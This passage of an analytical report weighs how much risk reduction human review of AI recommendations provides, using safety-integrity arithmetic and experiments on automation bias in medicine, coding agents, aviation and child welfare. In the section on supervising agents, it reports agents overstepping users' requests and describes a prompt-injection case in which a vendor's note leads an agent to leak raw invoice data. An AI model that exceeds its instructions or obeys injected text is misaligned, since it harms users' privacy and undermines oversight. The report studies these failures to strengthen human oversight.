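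However, the drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm, because a card told them what was wrong. A person who reviews AI recommendations gets no such card, and most of the job is noticing the error. The drills are therefore good evidence that trained operators can carry out a known response, but little evidence of how many wrong recommendations a reviewer would miss.

According to Bridges and colleagues, most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms, and a major problem is that analysts pick failure probabilities from a list without validating them at their own site.

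Baybutt is stricter about which human contributions count. In his version of the risk graph, he gives no credit for training, procedures, experience, or monitoring and surveillance, and he credits a response to an alarm only if there is time for it. In one of his examples, a stuck relief valve releases toxic gas, and detectors warn the operators. He counts their response as a safeguard, so the plant needs only a further SIL 1 function. In another, an operator puts the wrong catalyst into a reactor and starts a runaway reaction. A pressure alarm sounds, but he gives no credit for the operators' response because they would have to act immediately. The plant needs a SIL 3 function even though it has an automatic system to quench the reaction.

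An instruction to check every AI recommendation looks more like a procedure, which Baybutt would not count, than a response to an alarm. An alarm signals that something is wrong, usually based on a separate sensor, and the operator's response is fixed in advance. A recommendation arrives whether or not anything is wrong, and the reviewer may have to work out the right setting from scratch. In Bridges and colleagues' terms, that can easily amount to diagnosing a novel fault.

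A plant could make the review more like an alarm response by giving the reviewer explicit limits, such as rejecting any pressure setting above 40 bar. But a simple automatic checker could apply the same limits more reliably. A human reviewer is most useful for catching errors that no rule covers, like the insulin doses that made nurses uneasy, and LOPA gives no credit for that. The review may still prevent accidents, but engineers can't assume that it prevents nine in ten.

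### A worked example

Suppose an AI system recommends settings for a chemical plant, and an operator reviews them before anyone applies them. Four numbers determine how often its errors do harm:

yearly harm = recommendations × share wrong × miss rate × chance that an executed error harms

Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 1% of them are wrong, and one in 1,000 of the wrong ones would cause a dangerous overpressure if someone carried it out. Without review, the miss rate is 100%, so the plant can expect 0.1 overpressures a year.

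The vessel has a relief valve, which fails one time in ten. That rate allows for human error. Several companies found that staff had mistakenly left 1% to 4% of the shut-off valves next to relief valves closed, even when they were tagged to stay open. Bridges and colleagues report that the industry's guideline therefore sets the failure probability of such relief valves at 0.1 until a plant can prove a better figure or installs a more reliable safeguard.

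With the relief valve, the expected frequency of accidents falls to 0.01 a year. If the company tolerates only 0.00002 a year, or one in 50,000 years, it needs another layer. It chooses an automatic limit checker that blocks dangerous settings. The checker's probability of failure must be at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002, which is SIL 2.

The operator's review can relax this requirement, depending on the miss rate:

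| Miss rate | Accidents per year without the checker | Permitted failure probability of the checker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 0.01 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.0022 | SIL 2 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.004 | SIL 2 |
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.01 | SIL 1 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |

The first row also describes an acting system, which applies its settings without review. An advisory system whose reviewer misses 90% of the errors needs almost the same protection, and one whose reviewer misses half of them still needs SIL 2. The requirement drops to SIL 1 only if the reviewer misses no more than 20%. If LOPA were applied strictly, the threshold would be 10%, because Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a reviewer who misses more than that.

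The reviewer reduces the risk by a factor of 1 divided by the miss rate, which is ten for a miss rate of 10% and about 1.1 for 90%. Plants normally can't credit a person with more than a tenfold reduction, and each SIL also covers a factor of ten, so a human check can lower the required SIL by at most about one level. With a tenfold reduction, a hazard that calls for SIL 1 may need no SIL, but one that calls for SIL 3 still needs SIL 2. The traditional rule for assistance systems that Braband and Schäbe describe gives human checks much more credit, since a system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it.

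Companies have a financial reason to claim the credit anyway. Raising a single safety function by one level can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Torres-Echeverria. Bridges and colleagues have often seen analysts "cook" other factors in the calculation when the first answer was too high, and analysts could just as easily enter 0.1 for the reviewer.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching dangerous errors as harmless ones. Suppose that 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations in a year are conspicuous but harmless, and the other ten are subtle and dangerous. A reviewer who catches the 90 and misses the ten has a miss rate of only 10%, but doesn't reduce the risk at all. A reviewer can also reduce the risk by more than the overall miss rate implies, if the most dangerous settings are so extreme that anyone would notice them. The formula should therefore use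 the miss rate for errors that could cause the accident in question.

### What the unchanged-execution rate can reveal

Plants and hospitals rarely know their miss rate, because measuring it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. They can much more easily count how many recommendations people carried out unchanged, but they can't work out from that figure alone how much the review reduces the risk.

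Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that two reviewers each reject 30 of the 1,000:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 18 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 12 | 28 |
| Unchanged-execution rate | 97% | 97% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 90% |
| Risk reduction | tenfold | 1.1-fold |

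In the plant described above, only the first reviewer would justify a SIL 1 checker, although both reviewers have the same unchanged-execution rate.

The second reviewer may even make the plant less safe. Someone has to choose a different setting for each of the 28 good recommendations this reviewer rejected. If three of those replacements are wrong, the plant ends up with 21 errors, one more than with no review. The first reviewer would reduce the errors from 20 to 14 even if bad settings replaced all 12 of the good recommendations that reviewer rejected.

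The unchanged-execution rate does become informative when combined with an estimate of how many recommendations are wrong. A reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations he or she changes. The share of errors caught is therefore at most the share of recommendations changed divided by the share wrong, which gives a lower limit for the miss rate:

miss rate ≥ 1 − (1 − unchanged-execution rate) ÷ share wrong

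For example, if 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and people carry out 99% unchanged, the reviewer changes ten. Even if all ten changes correct an error, 40 of the 50 errors pass. The miss rate is therefore at least 80%, and the review reduces the risk by a factor of 1.25 at best.

The same reasoning applies to the physicians in the study by Ying and colleagues, who did not adopt eight of 760 recommended insulin doses. If 20 of the doses had been dangerously wrong, at least 12, or 60%, would have reached a patient. The physicians' review could qualify for a tenfold credit only if no more than eight doses were dangerously wrong.

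The limit can show that a review is too weak to deserve credit, but not that a review is good. If the reviewer changes at least as many recommendations as are wrong, as the two reviewers above did, the formula gives zero or a negative number, which provides no information about the miss rate. The formula also requires an estimate of the share of recommendations that are wrong, which is hard to obtain for language models.

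To show that a review is good, someone has to test it with recommendations known to be wrong, as experiments on automation bias do. A plant could adapt the alarm drills by mixing a few deliberately wrong settings into the queue and withdrawing them before they take effect. By the same arithmetic as for the drills, the reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29 wrong settings to support a miss rate of 10% or less with 95% confidence.

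### When the reviewer and the AI fail together

Even a measured miss rate can be too low if the test leaves out situations where the AI system and the reviewer fail for the same reason. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event defeats several safeguards at once.

The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a tank in which one sensor measures the liquid level for both the control system and the emergency shutdown. If the sensor wrongly shows a low level, the control system opens a valve to let in more liquid. The shutdown should stop the tank from overfilling, but it gets the same low reading and does nothing. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would understate the risk, because one broken sensor is enough to cause the accident.

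A reviewer who sees only the AI system's own summary is in the same position as this shutdown. Suppose the AI system misreads the pressure in a vessel as 20 bar when it is 35, and recommends more heat. Its summary gives the pressure as 20 bar, at which more heat is the right choice, so even a careful reviewer could still approve the recommendation. The review is therefore not an independent layer of protection against this error.

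British regulators have applied this principle to operators. A presentation by HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) states that an operator is not an independent layer if they rely on the plant control system's own sensor and alarm display, or if they have other demands on their time. HSE would not accept a claim for credit in either case. Many people who review AI recommendations would fail on both counts, since they work from what the software shows them and do the review alongside their main job.

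A little arithmetic shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of ordinary errors, but all of those in which the summary is wrong in the same way as the recommendation. If a share *c* of the errors is of this second kind, the overall miss rate is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1

If 30% of the errors also distort the summary, the miss rate is 37%, and the reviewer reduces the risk less than threefold instead of tenfold. In the plant example, the checker would need SIL 2 again if more than about one in nine dangerous errors had a shared cause.

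A second reviewer adds little when the same misleading summary can fool both reviewers. Two people who each miss 10% of errors independently would together miss only 1%. If the summary makes both of them miss the error in 30% of cases, one reviewer misses 37% of errors and two still miss about 31%. The Bureau of Indian Standards makes a similar point about machines. Two identical shutdown systems that each reduce the risk about 3,300-fold do not reduce it ten-million-fold together, because they share technology, specifications and the people who install and maintain them.

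Torres-Echeverria points out that neither of the two methods for assigning SILs accounts for such failures by itself. An analyst has to notice the shared cause and then deny credit to one of the layers or switch to a fault tree. The shared cause may be harder to notice with AI advice than with a shared sensor. A wiring diagram shows an engineer that two systems use the same sensor, but not where a reviewer gets the information to judge a recommendation.

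In its guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards prefers changing the design so that the layers are physically separate and work in different ways. For a reviewer, this could mean reading the pressure directly from an instrument, or writing down a setting before seeing the AI system's recommendation. If the AI system misreads a correct signal, a reviewer who looks at the instrument can notice the discrepancy. But if the instrument is wrong, it will mislead both of them unless the reviewer has a second one, and even that may fail in the same way if it has the same type of connection to the vessel.

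The automatic checker needs the same scrutiny. If it compares the recommended setting with a limit calculated from the pressure value in the AI system's output, it will approve the extra heat just as the reviewer did. Its SIL would then be misleading, however reliable its hardware is. The relief valve does not have this weakness, because it opens in response to the actual pressure in the vessel.

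## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

Researchers can measure miss rates by giving people cases with known answers. They either plant errors in the advice or use errors that an AI system made, then count how many the participants miss. In the experiments described here, participants missed between about 24% and 80% of the errors, compared with the 10% that would justify a tenfold credit.

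### Cockpits and mammograms

This research began with aircraft automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student participants had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. *Automation*, a report on the same research, adds that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so its overall harm came from the few events it got wrong.

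Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not point it out.

Radiologists make both kinds. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly:

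| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested grade was wrong, inexperienced readers misgraded 80% of the mammograms and very experienced readers misgraded 55%. Automation bias accounts for only part of these errors, since readers also misgraded about a fifth of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct.

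Another mammography study tracked readers' eye movements. When the AI system failed to flag a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A rule that someone must approve every suggestion would do little to prevent such errors of omission, because there is no suggestion to reject.

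### Physicians advised by language models

Training physicians to be critical of AI does not seem to be enough to stop wrong advice from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those given unaltered recommendations.

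The 76.1% is an average over all six cases. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases without planted errors, they must have been wrong on about 38% of the three with them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the error rate was probably higher among those who saw the wrong advice.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used a model's own errors instead of planted ones. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice, each in a different format. The ranges in the table depend on whether the model's explanation was right or wrong.

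| Format of the advice | Share of advice wrong | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed | Accuracy compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 25% | 25–31% | 81–90% | +5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 35% | 63–80% | 75–88% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | 91–94% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain in accuracy from showing the reasoning was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes, while a list of five diagnoses looked complete and discouraged them from considering others. But the reasoning format also contained the fewest wrong diagnoses. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed wrong advice about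 as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

People may also agree with wrong advice because they would have made the same mistake anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only 140. When a wrong suggestion was displayed, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When a wrong suggestion was hidden, the physician still made a matching error in 19 of 47 (40%).

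The difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Even if it is real, automation bias explains less than a third of the errors that got through. The rest are closer to what engineers call common-cause failures, because the same symptoms misled both the assistant and the physician. The miss rate for patients is 57% whatever the cause. The assistant still helped overall. The share of consultations in which the physician included the correct diagnosis in a list of up to three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

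### People who supervise AI agents

People may review an AI agent's work by judging the finished product or by approving individual tool calls. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people who could program in Python review finished code. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automated check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

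The participants readily noticed the visible failures but handed in 43 of 71 hidden defects (61%) uncorrected. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they had checked the work.

Approving tool calls is also difficult because a harmless-looking call can complete a harmful plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

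Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers used each of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
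| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. The extra gain from arranging them well could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

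In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

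Another group had help from an AI model, which allowed eight routine actions by itself and asked the participants about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The participants still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions. Including those that their rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the overreaching actions went through. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

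Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that had to approve or reject each action, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The miss rate for actions that users would regret may therefore be lower than 40%.

### From miss rates to risk reduction

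The table shows the risk reduction calculated from the miss rate in each experiment. For the mammograms and the trial in Pakistan, every wrong answer on a case with wrong advice counts as a miss.

| Study and condition | Share wrong | Miss rate | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 30% | 80% | 1.2-fold |
| Same study, very experienced readers | 30% | 55% | 1.8-fold |
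| Trial in Pakistan (estimate) | 50% | 38% | 2.6-fold |
| Spitzer and colleagues, one diagnosis | 25% | 25–31% | 3.3- to 4-fold |
| Same study, five diagnoses | 35% | 63–80% | 1.3- to 1.6-fold |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, advice displayed | 36% | 57% | 1.8-fold |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 33% | 61% | 1.7-fold |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 55% | 1.8-fold |
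| Same study, best display | 50% | 24% | 4.1-fold |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40% | 2.5-fold |
| Same study, users' own rules | 39% | 60% | 1.7-fold |

None of these reviewers comes close to a tenfold reduction. At any of these miss rates, the automatic checker in the earlier chemical plant example would still need SIL 2, the same as with no review.

Human review is still useful because stopping three out of four unsafe actions prevents a lot of harm, even if it doesn't change the safety integrity level (SIL).

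Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic safeguard, which traced where each file's contents had come from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. In 120 attacks on each of two small AI models, it cut the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 for the first model and from 58 to 7 for the second. This more than eightfold reduction was about twice what the best display achieved with human reviewers, and the safeguard prevented only four more harmless tasks per model from being completed. But the tests of the safeguard and the display used different cases, and the safeguard had a complete record of what the agent did. When attackers adapted to the safeguard, harmful actions for the first model rose from 6 to 12.

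### Good advice that people reject

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists departed from a correct diagnosis in 6% to 25% of cases, depending on the format and on whether the explanation was right. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, including those who could see its answers. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps the patient only if the radiologist then finds the right one, whereas denying an agent's unsafe request is enough to prevent the harm.

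*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that supports the same conclusion. In it, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so physicians who had access missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

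How much people rely on AI varies a lot between groups. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement rather than the AI's. A hospital could therefore not assume that staff in different departments miss wrong advice at the same rate.

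Human review is meant to help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone, and sometimes it does, but not reliably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people working with computer-using agents outperformed the agents alone. It also cites a review of 106 experiments, in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, physicians with an AI assistant did better than physicians without it, but not significantly better than the assistant alone. The benefit was concentrated in hard cases. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 points in the easiest, where the physicians hardly needed help.

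### What helps people catch errors

Skill in the task helps people catch wrong advice but doesn't guarantee that they will. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the percentages are uncertain.

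The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes to AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations.

More time probably helps people catch errors, although none of these experiments compared different deadlines. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. The programmers also spent more of that time without typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. If so, counting clicks and keystrokes would be a poor way for an employer to measure how carefully someone reviews.

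Better explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web, half of them wrong. A new display listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Participants found errors faster with it, but the reported averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Their confidence in these mistaken judgements rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. In an earlier test of other displays, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

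A more promising remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces reliance on wrong advice. The paper reports a series of experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared advice given immediately with advice given after a first answer, and found no significant difference when the advice was wrong. But it had few such cases, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

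Having people commit to an answer before they see the advice also can't remove errors they would make on their own. In that experiment, participants' first answer agreed with the wrong advice in about 26% of cases. If all of those errors went through and participants rejected every other wrong recommendation, the review would reduce the risk only about fourfold.

### Rare errors and real stakes

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong. A system that bad would probably not stay in use for long. If a system is wrong once in 100 recommendations, its reviewer sees a long run of correct ones between errors and has good reason to check less carefully.

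Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If a single success has a similar effect outside the laboratory, people could miss considerably more errors in daily work than they do in experiments.

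Other differences would make real reviewers more careful. Nobody lost money or got hurt when a volunteer approved an unsafe action, whereas a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient and face a lawsuit. Physicians can also normally order tests or ask a colleague, which Cusacovich and colleagues did not allow. But participants in an experiment know that someone is studying their decisions, which may make them more alert than they would be at the end of a long shift.

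The medical experiments with language models used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes on such cases, but the mistakes they still make may be harder for a person to notice.

A more realistic experiment is possible but slow. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 2,900 recommendations to see the 29 errors needed to test for tenfold credit. That would take about 27 hours at 33 seconds each, the median time with Hossain and colleagues' best display.

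## Records of how often advice is carried out unchanged

Records from daily use can fill part of this gap, because people in hospitals, cockpits and offices respond to thousands of recommendations at work. But most of these records show only how often people carried out advice unchanged, not how often they missed errors in it. The rates also vary widely. Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction warnings, while programmers approve 97% of one AI agent's requests.

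### Drug alerts

When a physician prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic or that the drug interacts badly with another one. The physician can change the prescription or override the alert.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts of all kinds. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians also checked patients' records to judge whether the prescriber had a good reason to override.

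| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

For interaction alerts, one study found that none of the overrides were appropriate, and another found that 95% were. Hospitals probably differ in the quality of their alerts and in how strictly they judge overrides, so an override rate from one hospital is weak evidence about another.

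The reviewers examined only the alerts that physicians had overridden, so their data show how often physicians reject good advice. None of these figures is a miss rate, which would measure how often physicians follow an alert they should not.

That mistake seems to be common. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers examined 496 of the overrides and found 68.2% appropriate. If that share holds for all the overrides, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. Even if every alert they accepted was good, they ignored about a third of the good warnings (19 out of 59). The true figure may be lower, because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

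Applying the lower limit for the miss rate requires an estimate of the error rate. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. At that rate, 920 of every 1,000 alerts would be insignificant. If staff overrode alerts at the pooled rate of 79.8%, they would override 798 and follow at least 122 of the insignificant ones, a miss rate of at least 13%. People who reject four in five recommendations could therefore still fail to earn a tenfold credit. Following a needless warning probably does little harm, though, and the greater danger is that staff dismiss some of the 80 alerts that matter. The centre withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, after which staff accepted more of them.

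Clinicians accept some kinds of alert more often than not. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert that appears when a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 of these alerts (63%). They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but 96% when the patient had not. Clinicians seem to have been using judgement, since reviewers often accept "patient tolerated before" as a good reason to override an alert. They may also have been renewing old prescriptions out of habit.

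### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If another aircraft comes too close, the system first alerts the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have the system, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that the pilots do not steer towards each other. The system reassesses the threat every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice.

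ACAS is an advisory system because pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they have very little freedom to refuse. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow the advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A conflict between an advisory and a controller's instructions contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. The standard assumption is that pilots react within five seconds. Under MIL-STD-882E, the display would probably belong to category 2, because the crew must immediately carry out a predetermined action.

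*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined how often pilots follow collision-avoidance advisories. It used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. For each of 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, it compared how fast the aircraft climbed or descended with what the advisory required.

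By a strict standard, pilots were following 38% of the advisories after eight seconds and 55% of those still active after 12 seconds. A more lenient method, which allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed, gives 55% and 54%, with roughly another 30% of pilots responding in the right direction but too weakly. Compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 33% by either method.

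The strict method also classed 34% of the early responses as movements in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect this figure is too high. For example, a climbing aircraft that receives an instruction to level off keeps climbing for a few seconds while the pilot reacts.

Pilots report much better compliance. *TCAS RA not followed*, by EUROCONTROL and IATA (the airlines' trade association), reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said they did not follow 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. The survey and the radar study may cover different flights, but many pilots probably believe they followed an advisory when they responded too late or too weakly, so asking people whether they follow advice is evidently a poor way to measure compliance.

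The radar data show how often pilots carried out advisories unchanged, but they give no miss rate because nobody determined which advisories were wrong. They also show that a person may accept good advice and carry it out badly, a problem the insulin and chemical plant examples left out. In layer of protection analysis, this would add a way for the safeguard to fail. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other at a greater vertical distance when pilots complied, but they had too few cases of seriously reduced separation to draw firm conclusions from those.

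Engineers responded by letting the system act. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research programme, proposed connecting the system to the autopilot because pilots often do not respond exactly as expected. Airbus offers such a mode, in which the autopilot, if switched on, flies the advisory. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have it, and by September 2021 so did 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family. To promote the mode, Airbus cites a EUROCONTROL finding that crews reacted correctly to only 58.7% of advisories. Airbus has a commercial interest in that argument, but the figure is close to the one from the lenient method.

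### Risk scores in child welfare and courts

A software fault in Pennsylvania produced some of the best evidence on whether people correct wrong advice at work. Staff on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that predicts how likely a child is to be reported again or placed in care outside the home. If the score for out-of-home care is 18 or more, the program labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop the case. They investigated only 66% of these cases.

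For a time, faulty database queries fed zeros into the calculation, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with the scores staff saw and what they did. An experiment that deliberately showed staff wrong scores would have been unethical, because a wrong score might leave a child in danger.

Staff investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label. Taken at face value, this miss rate from actual use means the review reduced the risk only about 1.8-fold. But the 57% probably overstates how often the label misled staff, because they investigated about 45% of all cases, and some of the wrongly labelled ones presumably deserved an investigation based on what the caller had said.

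Scores that were too low did much less damage. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, staff were about as likely to investigate it if the screen showed a far lower score as if it showed the correct one. They did not investigate roughly three in ten of these cases, but the wrong score does not seem to have been the reason. The radiologists described earlier did far worse when the AI system failed to flag a cancer.

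De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the hotline staff did well. The staff could look up the county's records themselves and had time to do so. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. And the program displayed only a number, so they had no summary to read in place of the records. The researchers could not test which of these reasons mattered. They also ask whether people hired after the program arrived would do as well, which is a serious concern for any employer that relies on experienced reviewers.

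Evidence from courts is less encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies of scores that help judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The scores reduced jailing less than their advocates had hoped, or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how often they followed the scores. One study found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A high override rate can therefore reflect prejudice rather than careful checking.

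Another study cited there examined sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A single miss rate would hide this difference, as well as the one in Allegheny County, where staff coped better with scores that were too low than with unwarranted mandatory labels.

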